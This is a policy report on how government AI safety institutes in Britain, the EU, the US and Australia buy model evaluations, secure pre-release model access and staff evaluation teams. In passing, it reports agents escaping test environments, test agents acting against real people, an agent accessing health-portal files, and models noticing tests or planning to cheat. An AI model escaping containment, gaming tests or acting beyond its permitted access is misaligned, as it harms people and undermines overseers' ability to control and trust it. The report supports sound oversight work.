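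The workshops are the part of the tender most likely to transfer capacity. Officials can't learn from the code alone why the evaluators chose a particular threshold, meaning the level of capability that should cause concern. Officials who took part in the workshop discussions about the threshold can defend it to a developer, or change it when the evidence changes. The standard procedure should help too, because new staff could follow it without having attended the workshops.

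Keeping the tools private to the Commission helps keep the tasks out of training data, but doesn't guarantee that the Commission can run the tools itself. If a contractor kept a tool on its own servers and ran it only for the Commission, the tool would arguably still be private. The contractor's staff would also know the tasks, so the Commission needs confidentiality terms that outlast the contract.

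The biological tests show why rights over older material matter. SecureBio (2026) says its work for the Commission includes writing new tests, measuring expert performance for comparison, building infrastructure to make testing more consistent, and adapting established evaluations such as its Virology Capabilities Test. The Commission could own everything SecureBio writes under the contract and still need a separate licence for the virology test, because the test predates the contract.

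The European Commission's notice doesn't mention source code, transcripts, elicitation records, training for AI Office staff or an exit plan. The contracts may still cover them, because a notice only summarises a purchase and such duties would normally appear in the full specification and draft contract. Anyone judging whether the Office can take over the work should check those documents. For Lot 6, they should also check whether the Office could keep using the interface after the supplier left, since the other five lots may come to depend on it.

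Even with good handover terms, the tender seems designed to leave the hardest work with contractors. The Commission gets the tools, but contractors supply red teaming and uplift studies as on-demand services. That is reasonable for occasional uplift studies but not for red teaming, which every important model needs.

Technopolis expects to work until the end of 2028, and FAR.AI's three years will end around then or shortly afterwards. The Commission took at least eight months to get from opening the tender to its first meeting with Technopolis in January 2026. If a new tender took as long, the Office would have to know by spring 2028 which tests it could run itself and which it needed to buy again.

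### What Britain bought

AISI has tended to buy parts of evaluations and support for its own researchers. One of its first purchases, recorded in DSIT's *Amendment to 'Creating suites of tasks ('evals')* (2024), was sets of tasks for testing AI systems. DSIT extended that contract to the end of March 2024 and raised its value to £232,517.64. DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* describes another purchase, a suite of automated tests meant to cover all relevant chemical and biological capabilities.

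In August 2024 AISI sought a contractor for the next stage of that work. DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024) offered £950,000 for 12 months, with a possible six-month extension. The contractor would help calibrate autograders, support human uplift studies and carry out compliance evaluations, which test whether a model goes along with harmful requests. The stated aim was to help AISI's team "develop and conduct" evaluations. A contract on those terms gives the institute's own staff practice in the work. Staff who calibrate an autograder with a contractor should find it easier to calibrate the next one alone.

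The institute also bought test material that it could withhold from developers. DSIT's *Private Capture the Flag Evaluations* (2024), an order form from September 2024, names the research organisation Rethink Priorities as the supplier of private hacking tasks.

AISI then paid a company, Smarter Society, £2.3 million to administer a fund for external evaluations from 21 October 2024 to 31 March 2025, aiming to "massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite" (DSIT, 2025). The public record doesn't separate the administrator's fee from any money for the people who wrote the tests.

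A fund can reach specialists who would never bid for a government contract. But it puts an administrator between the institute and the authors, so the administrator's agreement with each author has to cover the rights and records the institute needs. A fund that runs for little more than five months also leaves little time to reject poor tests and ask for better ones. AISI had technical staff who could sort through the results, but a smaller institute could end up with hundreds of tests it had no time to check.

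In January 2025 DSIT announced plans for a framework agreement, which sets common terms with several suppliers so that a buyer can place orders more quickly. DSIT's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025) estimated the agreement's value at £19.5 million over three years. The plans covered nine areas, including chemistry and biology, cyber misuse, safeguards, persuasion and autonomous systems. Suppliers would have to meet a basic government cybersecurity standard and be able to hold sensitive official material. DSIT expected to publish the formal contract notice on 1 May 2025, but it is unclear whether the framework went ahead.

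Such a framework would be a good place for handover clauses, because the institute would negotiate them once and every order would include them. It would make the institute less dependent on any one supplier only if each area had at least two capable firms.

DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) reports another large AISI purchase, a contract with Rethink Priorities UK on 1 July. Its total value was £5 million, against an initial estimate of £2.5 million, which is more than half the combined value of the six EU lots. DSIT gave quality 70% of the marks, price 20% and social value 10%. The published criteria don't show whether quality included the contractor's plan for handing over its work. An institute that cares about transfer could reserve some marks for a handover plan, since bidders will put effort into whatever the buyer scores.

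The British approach depends on people who can combine the parts and notice when one is faulty. A new institute with two or three evaluators would find that difficult, and might do better to buy a complete package for each risk, as the EU did. It could buy smaller pieces in the next round of contracts, once its staff had worked through a few complete tests.

### Two American agreements

In February 2025, what was then the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The institute and Scale's research lab would together design tests in areas such as mathematics, reasoning and coding. Scale would run the tests for developers of any size, who would choose whether to share the results with the government.

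In its announcement, Scale AI presented the arrangement as an alternative to building state capacity. It argued that without efficient outside testing, governments would have to build their own infrastructure, which would be slow, expensive and probably still insufficient for the demand. The company had an obvious commercial interest in that argument, but the point about demand is fair, because a government institute can't test every model from every small developer.

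The agreement would still have left the US institute poorly placed to take over. The institute would have helped decide what to test and gained some understanding of the methods, but Scale would have kept the practical experience of running the tests. The institute would also have seen only the results that developers chose to share, and developers are less likely to share bad ones. A government that wants to use this arrangement should at least require copies of the tests and the right to run them itself on any AI model it can access.

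Much less is public about the American work with SecureBio. SecureBio says that CAISI gave it an award for biological evaluations before its EU contract, but gives no value, dates or terms. This is not enough to tell whether CAISI received tests it could run itself or only the results.

### Dependence, conflicts and repeated errors

An institute can become dependent on a supplier when nobody else offers the service. In October 2025 AISI commissioned a review of its risk assessment methods from SaferAI, a French organisation, for £63,542.92. DSIT's *Justification* (2025) records a single tender and an "absence of competition for technical reasons". Losing SaferAI would have done little harm because the job was small, but the same lack of alternatives would be serious for a test needed before every major release. Competition varies by subject, and the cyber and autonomy contract that Rethink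 Priorities UK won attracted 18 bids.

An institute can become dependent on a contractor even if it chose that contractor competitively. After two years, the contractor knows the institute's systems and people, and a rival has to bid without that knowledge. The institute can narrow the gap by collecting code and documentation throughout the contract and showing them to serious bidders under confidentiality terms. It can also pay a second firm to rerun a sample of the tests each year, which checks the results and keeps another supplier familiar with the work. Using openly available software such as Inspect would make it easier for that firm to take over. Dividing a purchase into lots by risk, as the EU did, limits the damage if one contractor fails, although each lot may still have only one consortium.

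Contractors that also work for developers present different problems. FedScoop notes that Scale AI mainly provides training data for AI. A company in that business might be reluctant to embarrass a customer. It could also leak private test tasks into the data it sells, even by accident, and a model trained on that data would then score too well. The public accounts contain no evidence of either problem at Scale.

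The contract could require the contractor to disclose what it earns from each developer and to report any change in its ownership or major customers. This would be more practical than banning evaluators with income from developers, because a ban would exclude many of the few people who can do the work. Staff who handled private tasks would not work on products for developers during the contract or for some time afterwards. The institute would keep all the transcripts, choose which ones to examine, and write the conclusions itself. If a developer supplied a large share of the contractor's income, the institute would have someone else test that developer's models.

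The EU has begun to consider common standards for evaluators. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published on 12 June, the AI Office invited experts to an online workshop on evaluators' independence and qualifications, tentatively planned for 15 July. The workshop concerns outside organisations that developers hire to evaluate their models under the EU's Code of Practice. The Office stated that it wouldn't cover the independent experts whom the Commission can appoint for its own evaluations. Any resulting standard would therefore not automatically bind the contractors in the €9.08 million tender, even though some of them might also want to work for developers. The Commission could write the same requirements into its own contracts, and national institutes could copy them.

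The Office planned to select participants partly for their experience in evaluating models. It needs that expertise, but many people with it work for organisations the standard would govern. They could favour qualifications they already hold and newcomers lack, which would increase dependence on existing suppliers. A standard based on demonstrated work, such as finding faults the buyer has planted in a test, would be fairer to new firms.

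The third danger arises when several governments use the same supplier. SecureBio has contracts on both sides of the Atlantic, and SaferAI reviewed AISI's methods before joining the EU consortium on CBRN risks. If a supplier gave two governments a test with wrong answers in its marking scheme, both would get the same misleading score, and each might take the other's result as confirmation. A mistaken assumption about how an attacker would use a model could do more harm, since every test built on it would examine the wrong steps. No public case of such a repeated error has emerged from these contracts.

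Governments that buy the same test from one supplier can compare results more easily and avoid paying separately for work that needs the same few virologists. The contract should require the supplier to disclose which tasks, code and rubrics it has supplied elsewhere, and to tell every client when it finds a fault. The institute should have another team write some of the tasks and independently mark a sample of the answers. Confidentiality clauses need an exception that lets governments tell one another which supplier's test they used, because otherwise they would not know that their matching results came from the same source.

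## Securing access to the models

A contractor can hand over its code, test tasks and records to an institute, but it usually can't hand over its access to an unreleased model. The developer granted that access to the contractor for a particular purpose, under an agreement the institute never signed. If institute staff took over the contractor's account, the contractor would probably be in breach of that agreement, and the developer could close the account. The institute therefore needs its own agreement with each developer, or a law that requires developers to give it access.

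The contractor's agreement with the developer can also restrict what the institute receives before the handover. An institute may pay for the full record of every test attempt and then discover that the contractor has promised the developer to keep those records confidential. Before signing, the institute should ask bidders whether they have made such promises and whether their agreements let anyone else use their access to the models.

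If an institute plans to take over a test from a contractor, it is better for the institute to hold the access agreement from the start and name the contractor as an authorised user. The institute then keeps its access when the contractor leaves. A new institute may struggle to get such an agreement, because developers have little reason to trust a body that has never handled an unreleased model. It could begin with a three-way agreement with the developer and the contractor that lets its staff sit in on the contractor's tests and sets a fixed date for transferring the access to the institute.

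### What each level of access reveals

Access can mean anything from an ordinary customer account to a full copy of the model.

| Access | What the institute gets | What it can find out | What it still can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The product any customer can buy | Whether the safeguards hold against an ordinary user | Whether the model could have done what it refused to do |
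| Early version | The model, or something close to it, before release | Dangerous abilities, while the developer can still delay or add safeguards | Whether later changes affect the result |
| Reduced safeguards | A version with filters off or fewer trained refusals | What an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards | How hard it is to get past them |
| Visible reasoning | The text the model writes while working towards an answer | Whether the model noticed the test, misread the task or planned to cheat | What influenced the answer without appearing in the text |
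| Further training | Permission to train the model on the institute's own examples | Whether cheap training removes the safeguards or brings out abilities that prompts missed | What happens inside the model |
| Weights | The trained parameters, to run on the institute's computers | How the model processes a request internally, and whether a result holds up years later | How the developer's full product behaves, with its filters and monitoring |

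Institutes can combine these levels, and different tests need different combinations. Suppose a model completes 5 of 100 harmful tasks with its safeguards on and 60 with them reduced. The safeguards provide most of the protection, so the institute should find out how easily someone could bypass them. If the model completed 5 both times, the other 95 tasks would probably be beyond it for now. A tester with only a customer account couldn't tell these cases apart, because the score would be 5 in both.

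An institute that asks for a model with reduced safeguards should find out exactly which safeguards the developer has removed, because a model that still refuses half the tasks will look less capable than it is. The developer can switch off filters, which are separate software, but trained refusals are part of the model, and removing them takes further training that the developer may not have done.

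Access to the model's reasoning matters most for testing autonomous behaviour and for checking whether an agent cheated. Developers often show customers only a summary of the reasoning, so the institute may have to ask for the full text. The ability to train the model further is most useful for estimating what would happen if someone stole or published the weights, since anyone who had them could also train the model. A developer can allow this training through an interface without handing over the weights.

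Developers have the most to lose by sharing weights, and most of the tests described so far don't need them. A new institute could start by asking for early versions of models and for versions with reduced safeguards, because there is a public precedent for both. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give the American centre models with reduced or removed safeguards, and the centre has tested some models that remain unreleased. The announcement doesn't mention developers sharing full reasoning or weights, or allowing further training.

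### Terms to settle with the developer

The time available before release determines which tests are possible. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports that, under a US executive order of June 2026, the government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access before a model goes to its first trusted partners. Thirty days would barely cover all three tiers of AISI's testing, and the actual period may be shorter. The period should start when the model first works on the institute's systems, since a week of setting up accounts can use up much of a short window.

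The agreement also has to allow enough use of the model. An institute that can make only one attempt at a time will complete few attempts in a month on a range like Zero Energy. A developer that changes the model after the test should tell the institute and let it repeat a sample of tasks on the final version.

Institutes and developers need to negotiate logging because both have good reason to want control of the records. When an institute sends its private tasks through a developer's interface, the developer's logs can capture them, and the tasks could end up in training data. Questions about weapons could also reveal what a government knows. But developers have seen agents escape from test environments and want to notice if it happens again. As a compromise, the developer could keep usage counts and automatic alerts but delete the prompts and answers after a fixed period, while the institute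 keeps the full record. For the most sensitive work, the American agreements support testing in classified environments.

A right to publish is worth little if the developer can delay publication indefinitely. The institute could give the developer a set number of days to point out factual errors and trade secrets, and keep the final decision on everything else. Its right to warn its government should not depend on publication. A hospital network may need to know about a new kind of attack long before the institute and the developer agree on a report's wording.

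The 2026 dispute over British access suggests another term. Where the law allows, the developer should have to tell the institute promptly if another government asks the developer to withhold a model. The institute could then move staff to other work instead of waiting for the model.

### Voluntary agreements in Britain and the United States

Britain has the longest record of relying on companies' consent. AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that compelling companies to share models would require legislation.

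As of May 2026 the American centre had agreements with five developers. Those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI were new, and The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI as the other two. The Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships date from 2024, and Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying they were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, but one model may go through several, so that figure can't show whether it tested more models than AISI.

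The five agreements also cover assessment after release and allow evaluators from elsewhere in government to take part. Both terms would suit a small institute, because access with reduced safeguards is still useful after a model is released, and a health ministry or intelligence service may have specialists the institute lacks.

The June executive order added a second voluntary route, run by the national security agencies. They measure a model's hacking ability against classified benchmarks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered". The Federation of American Scientists criticises the order for letting the same official set the standard and apply it. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that the White House finished the testing framework by early August. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety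 review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that the White House has declined to publish the framework and that groups on the left and right have asked for its release. A foreign institute therefore can't tell from public rules which models an American review might delay, or for how long.

Access is voluntary in both the United States and Britain, but the American centre has more leverage. It belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary used export controls in June to restrict two of Anthropic's models, and a developer that refused it access would know the department had such powers. Britain has no comparable power over an American company, so another country that copied the British arrangement would rely on developers' goodwill and have little recourse if they refused.

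### Legal powers in the EU and a proposed duty in Australia

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model without the developer's consent under Article 92 of the AI Act. It can do so when the developer's documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating risks that could affect the EU as a whole. It can demand access through an interface or by other technical means, including source code, and must give reasons and a deadline. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

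The European Commission probably can't use its power under Article 92 of the EU AI Act to guarantee itself a test before release, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to those a developer places on the EU market. It may have even less authority over a model that the developer offers only to selected American organisations. A member state's institute can't use the power itself, but its staff might gain access if the Commission appointed them as independent experts for an evaluation.

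The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, through negotiation. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered access in late May and that the two sides then argued for months over its type and scope. American restrictions complicated the talks. ENISA was testing the model by 10 September, but Anthropic had already launched Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. The talks show how long it can take to settle the details even when a developer has agreed in principle. They are a poor test of the Commission's powers, which took effect after the talks began.

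Australia plans to legislate too. On 10 November 2026 its government proposed six duties for frontier AI companies that want to operate there, according to iTnews. One is to "allow independent evaluation of their models". The others cover security controls, risk management, rapid incident reporting, published safety frameworks and keeping up with rule changes. A new regulator would impose penalties, and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. The proposal followed an incident in June in which an OpenAI agent got into files connected with a government health portal.

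The government has not published a draft law. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the main questions still open, including which companies would be covered and what independent evaluation would involve. A parliamentary committee recommended the same six duties in its early advice and was due to report in full by 30 November. The definition of an independent evaluator will matter most to the Australian institute. If a company could meet the duty by hiring a private firm of its choice, the institute might receive only a report and gain no access of its own.

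The strongest reason to legislate is that an institute can hire and plan without relying on a company's continued goodwill. But a developer compelled by law may provide only the minimum. One acting willingly might build a special version of its model and lend an engineer to explain odd results, and that kind of help is hard to require by statute. A small country also has to consider that a company might release its models there late, or not at all.

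A law requiring access to models also binds only the developer, not its home government. If the US government forbade an American company to share a model abroad and another country's law required it to, the company would have to break one of the laws or leave the other country's market. Countries that legislate would still need an understanding with the United States, where most frontier developers are based.

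### The 2026 dispute over access

The American government began restricting foreign access in June. On the 12th, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and its more widely available counterpart, Fable 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic suspended access for all customers to avoid difficulties in complying, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

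Lutnick's stated reason was to protect technology essential to national security. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026) gives two further reasons from unconfirmed reports: Amazon and other companies had warned that users could get round the models' safeguards, and officials feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. Anthropic said it understood that the government knew of a way to bypass one of Fable 5's safeguards, according to ARY News' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026).

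The US government relaxed the order for more than 100 American organisations on 26 June and lifted it on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). In the same period, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners before any wider release. A British minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It is unclear whether AISI could keep using them while the order was in force.

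At a meeting in Seoul in July, delegates from other institutes wanted the United States to share relevant information before it imposed restrictions like those on Mythos again. This account comes from Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's institute, in Yoo (2026), *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*. In August CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for their lists of partners. The White House called participation voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

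Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. The Financial Times reported this about a week later, adding that comparable American organisations did get access. According to The Indian Express, AISI has since confirmed in a letter that it did not get the model, and said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had it. This suggests that Anthropic's decision was based on nationality more than on a dispute with AISI, but the company gave no public reason. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that the British government responded to the Financial Times story by pointing out that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

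On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until the US had reviewed them. It cited two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. The reported aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The senior official told Politico that this was American policy for "every new frontier model" (quoted in Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). If so, either British testers received GPT-6 Astra after an American review or the policy had exceptions.

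LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* links the White House request to the withholding of Mythos 5.1. That may be correct, but the Mythos decision became public two weeks before the request did, and nobody involved has confirmed the connection.

The Telegraph reported the American reversal on 11 October and credited it to lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The next day Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". But Gemini is a Google model, and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI has also published cyber tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, so it has had access to at least one newer OpenAI model. It is not publicly known whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely.

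Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing on 17 November, put the interruption at 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so the actual interruption may have been longer or shorter. They treat access as restored but no longer secure, and no later change is known. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that a country using someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

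Even a short interruption in access can make an institute miss a whole round of tests. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to Kelly's article, these are the models the White House wanted held back. If so, an agreement in October would come too late for AISI to test them before release.

### Working without early access

Open-weight models are the fallback that is hardest for outsiders to take away. An institute that downloads one gets nearly every level of access in the table, except to a pre-release version. It can remove the safeguards, read the full reasoning and train the model further without asking anyone. The American pre-release review covers only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). A government could change that, but later restrictions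 would not remove a copy the institute already had.

Open models are behind the best closed ones. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. An institute limited to open models would therefore learn roughly what the best closed models could do several months before. Several major models can be released in that time, and Anthropic alone released two in September.

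A high score from an open model can show that a dangerous ability already exists, but a low score is no evidence that closed models lack it. The measured gap applies only to hacking and could be wider or narrower for biology or deception. The two models also come from Chinese companies, and Kim has warned that tighter controls by China as well as the United States could leave other countries at a disadvantage.

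The lag between closed and open models is also a reason to keep trying for access to closed ones. If an institute finds a dangerous hacking ability in a closed model, its government may have four to seven months before anyone can download a similar model and remove its safeguards. Hospitals and power companies could use that time to fix their systems, but they would not get this warning if the institute tested only open models.

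An institute needs no special permission to test a model after release if it is on public sale, but it should check that the developer won't suspend its accounts for sending harmful requests. If its tests were ready, the institute could run something like AISI's lightest tier and report to ministers within a fortnight of release. It would also be testing the product people use. However, it could test the model only with its safeguards in place, and any harm might occur before the results were ready.

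The fallback also fails when a developer restricts a model to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos. In June it failed even for Fable 5, which Anthropic had meant for general use. The Australian Academy of Science complained in *To make AI work for Australia's interests* that Australian researchers and companies lost access to the most advanced models because of a decision made in another country. An institute can reduce this risk by negotiating access with reduced safeguards after release, which a developer may grant more readily than access before release.

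A country can get results on unreleased models by working with an institute that has access, but this exposes it to its partner's problems. A government that relied on AISI for an early view of Mythos 5.1 would have got nothing. Placing staff with the American centre might not have helped in June, because Lutnick's order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States. A country choosing this route should ask for written results it can keep and share with its own agencies, and get the developer's consent to this in advance. Its staff would learn more by running tests alongside the partner, but the country would still have the written results if its staff suddenly lost access.

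## Hiring and training the evaluation team

An institute gains little from permission to test a model before release if its staff can't finish the test in the few weeks the developer allows. Evaluation requires seven roles, although one person can fill more than one.

### Who does what in one evaluation

Suppose a developer gives an institute four weeks to test the hacking ability of an unreleased model. The person who manages relations with developers starts first, by getting written confirmation of the model's version and which safeguards the developer has removed. During the test, that person contacts the developer when an account stops working, so the engineers don't have to. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) describes similar work for an operations specialist, including sorting messages from AI providers, following up on them and flagging missed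 deadlines.

In a cyberattack evaluation, the subject expert is someone with experience of breaking into networks, who decides which steps of an attack to test and writes the tasks. In a biological test, a virologist might do this and also judge whether the model's instructions would work in a laboratory. The infrastructure engineer builds the target computers, isolates them from the internet and keeps many attempts running at once.

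The research engineer writes the code that gives the model its tasks, records every step and scores the result. According to *Misuse Red Team*, an AI Security Institute (AISI) job advert that closed on 30 September 2026, research scientists typically choose the questions, design the experiments and are responsible for the conclusions, while research engineers build the systems and are responsible for their speed and reliability. AISI lets staff alternate between the two roles, so a small institute could reasonably look for one person to do both.

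The elicitation specialist tries to raise the model's score. The AI Safety Institute's older *Research Scientist* advert describes a whole team that did this, using scaffolds, prompts and further training to get the model's best performance in each area of risk.

The statistician decides before the test how many tasks and attempts it needs, and afterwards what conclusions the result can support. Suppose the new model completes 12 of 40 tasks and its predecessor completed 9. If the two scores are independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 12 percentage points in the old model's favour to 27 in the new model's favour. Comparing the models task by task might narrow that range, but these scores don't justify telling a minister that the new model is a third better at hacking.

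The security officer decides who may see the model and the results, checks the isolation and can stop a run. AISI's disclosure that its test agents had acted against real people shows why someone needs that authority. By July 2026 AISI was also recruiting a specialist security engineer through its *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* listing. Even in a tiny institute, the security officer shouldn't be the engineer running the test, because that engineer will be under pressure to finish it.

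### What documents can teach

The division below is the author's own judgement. AISI's publications support it most directly for elicitation.

| Role | Learnable from documents | Learnable only by working with others |
|---|---|---|
| Research engineer | Test software, logging, scoring | Telling a model's failure from a software fault |
| Elicitation specialist | Experimental design, standard prompts and tools | What to try next, and when to stop |
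| Statistician | Sample sizes, confidence intervals | Which crashed or suspicious attempts to exclude |
| Subject expert | How to write questions and rubrics | Marking a half-right answer as other experts would |
| Infrastructure engineer | Setting up isolated computers and accounts | Rescuing a long run that is failing |
| Security officer | Clearance and handling rules | Deciding when odd behaviour justifies stopping a run |
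| Relations manager | The terms of the access agreement | Getting a quick, frank answer from a developer's engineers |

Published documents now cover much of the middle column. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has published the five steps it follows to write question sets, starting with how to make the questions hard enough to be informative. Its Engineering Playbook explains how to run tests, isolate them and control their cost. In *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, AISI acknowledges that evaluators had rarely written this work down and that each serious team had developed it from scratch.

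Elicitation is harder to learn this way. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls it "part science, part craft". A checklist covers most of the science: staff set a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot study, keep test answers out of the material they use for tuning, and report failed attempts. A team that does elicitation badly is in effect reporting on a much weaker model. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

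An evaluator's skill is mostly in noticing what is holding a model back. Suppose an agent fails 30 tasks, and in many of them it gives up after a command returns several thousand lines of text. Even with a checklist that includes fixing obvious failures, a trainee may read those transcripts and conclude that the tasks were too hard. A more experienced colleague would shorten the output and run the tasks again. Knowing when to stop is harder still. After a week without improvement, the model may have reached its limit, or the team may have run out of ideas. Trainees learn to tell the difference by judging that a model can do no better and then sometimes seeing someone else raise the score.

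AISI treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as changing norms, and has a working group to coordinate them. It also found that methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks, so a list of prompts that worked on last year's model may not help with this year's. A new institute therefore needs at least one person who has done this work before. Without one, it should place its own staff with an experienced team for at least one complete evaluation.

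### Pay

The AI Security Institute (AISI) offers most technical recruits between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its *Expression of Interest*. The pay combines a base salary with a "technical allowance", which at the top level are £74,605 and £70,395. Other governments with rigid pay scales could copy this arrangement. However, AISI's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base salary, so someone on £145,000 gets about £21,600 a year towards a pension instead of £42,000.

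AISI's total salaries have not kept up with prices. A copy of an AISI advert from April 2025 on the job site Jobijoba gives the same salary bands. At the lowest level, the base has since risen by £4,130, but AISI has cut the allowance by the same amount.

AI developers pay far more than AISI. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that many AISI employees turned down multimillion-dollar packages. Even a $2 million package would be about ten times AISI's pay ceiling of roughly $195,000. The article doesn't break the packages down by role, but the gap is probably smaller for statisticians, security officers and biologists, who get fewer offers from AI companies.

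AISI pays well compared with other public employers. In June 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a post for an engineer to build cyber test environments at £45,505 to £51,465. AISI's lowest band starts about £13,500 above that range. A government that offers ordinary research salaries can probably still fill some of the seven roles, but an elicitation specialist who has worked at a developer would take a very large pay cut.

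AISI makes up some of the difference with access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power, influence on policy and opportunities to publish. Some of its staff call the job a "tour of duty". A new institute may have no model access to offer, and developers may not grant any until it has good staff. In the meantime, it could offer candidates a placement with a partner institute.

Rules on conflicts of interest add to the cost of joining. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded AISI and chairs it, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after taking the job. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it looked as though it might soon be worth $900 billion. Few candidates will have that much to lose, but many who come from developers will own shares. An institute could let them keep the shares and bar them from testing that company's models, but in a team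 of five that might leave nobody able to do the tests.

### Five ways to build a team

The speeds in the table are the author's estimates, except for the British hiring figure.

| Route | Speed | Cost to the institute | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring from developers and non-profits | Months; Britain had 23 researchers after about 8 months | Highest salaries | Recruits leave early or have ties to a developer |
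| Secondment from a university or non-profit | Weeks to months | Usually all or part of a salary | The knowledge leaves with the person |
| Exchange with another institute | Up to a year, including the agreement | Travel, and a member of staff absent | The host keeps visitors away from sensitive work |
| Training by contractors | Starts with the contract | Part of the contract price | Staff learn one firm's habits, including its mistakes |
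| Retraining civil servants or university researchers | A year or more for engineering roles | Lowest salaries, but months of little output | Trainees never become good enough, or leave once they are |

Britain relied heavily on direct hiring. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), AISI's predecessor, reported that its ministry employed about 1,500 civil servants in June 2023 but only one frontier AI researcher, who had paused his PhD to join. Eleven weeks later the team had a combined 50 years of experience in frontier AI, some of it from Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Hogarth's second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, put the total at 150 years that October. DSIT reported that by February 2024 the institute had 23 technical researchers with 168 years of combined experience and wanted 50 to 60 people by the end of the year. The AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) counted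 just over 30 in May.

Total years of experience is a poor measure of testing capacity, because a veteran researcher who has never run an evaluation adds more years than two young engineers who have. The headcount is more useful, but other countries should treat it as close to a best case. The Taskforce added only two or three researchers a month on average, even though it had the prime minister's backing, promises of model access from three leading developers and an international summit to prepare for.

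An institute with no evaluators will struggle to judge applicants. The AI Security Institute gives technical candidates one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews, according to its *Careers* page. A new institute could ask a partner to set the assessment and sit on the interview panel.

AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas. But the two lower levels of security vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. A foreign elicitation specialist might therefore wait years to work with secret material. In the meantime, the specialist can improve the model's performance on harmless tasks of the same kind while a cleared colleague writes the sensitive scenarios.

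The EU AI Office accepts only EU citizens. Its 2026 call expects to fill about 40 contract posts during 2027, if the budget allows. Not all will go to evaluators, because the call also covers lawyers, paralegals and operations staff. It divides technology specialists into ten groups:

- machine learning
- software engineering
- AI safety, including model evaluation and red teaming
- security, including the ability to assess cyberattacks
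- particular risks, such as chemical and biological weapons or loss of control
- the social effects of AI
- computing infrastructure
- audit and compliance
- technical project management
- forecasting and quantitative analysis

The list covers most of the seven roles. It doesn't mention elicitation and has no separate category for statisticians, although the people who study social effects would design experiments and surveys. Applicants must also know a second EU language and pass a standard selection test, which will shrink the already small pool of candidates. Contracts last one year at first and can be extended up to six years.

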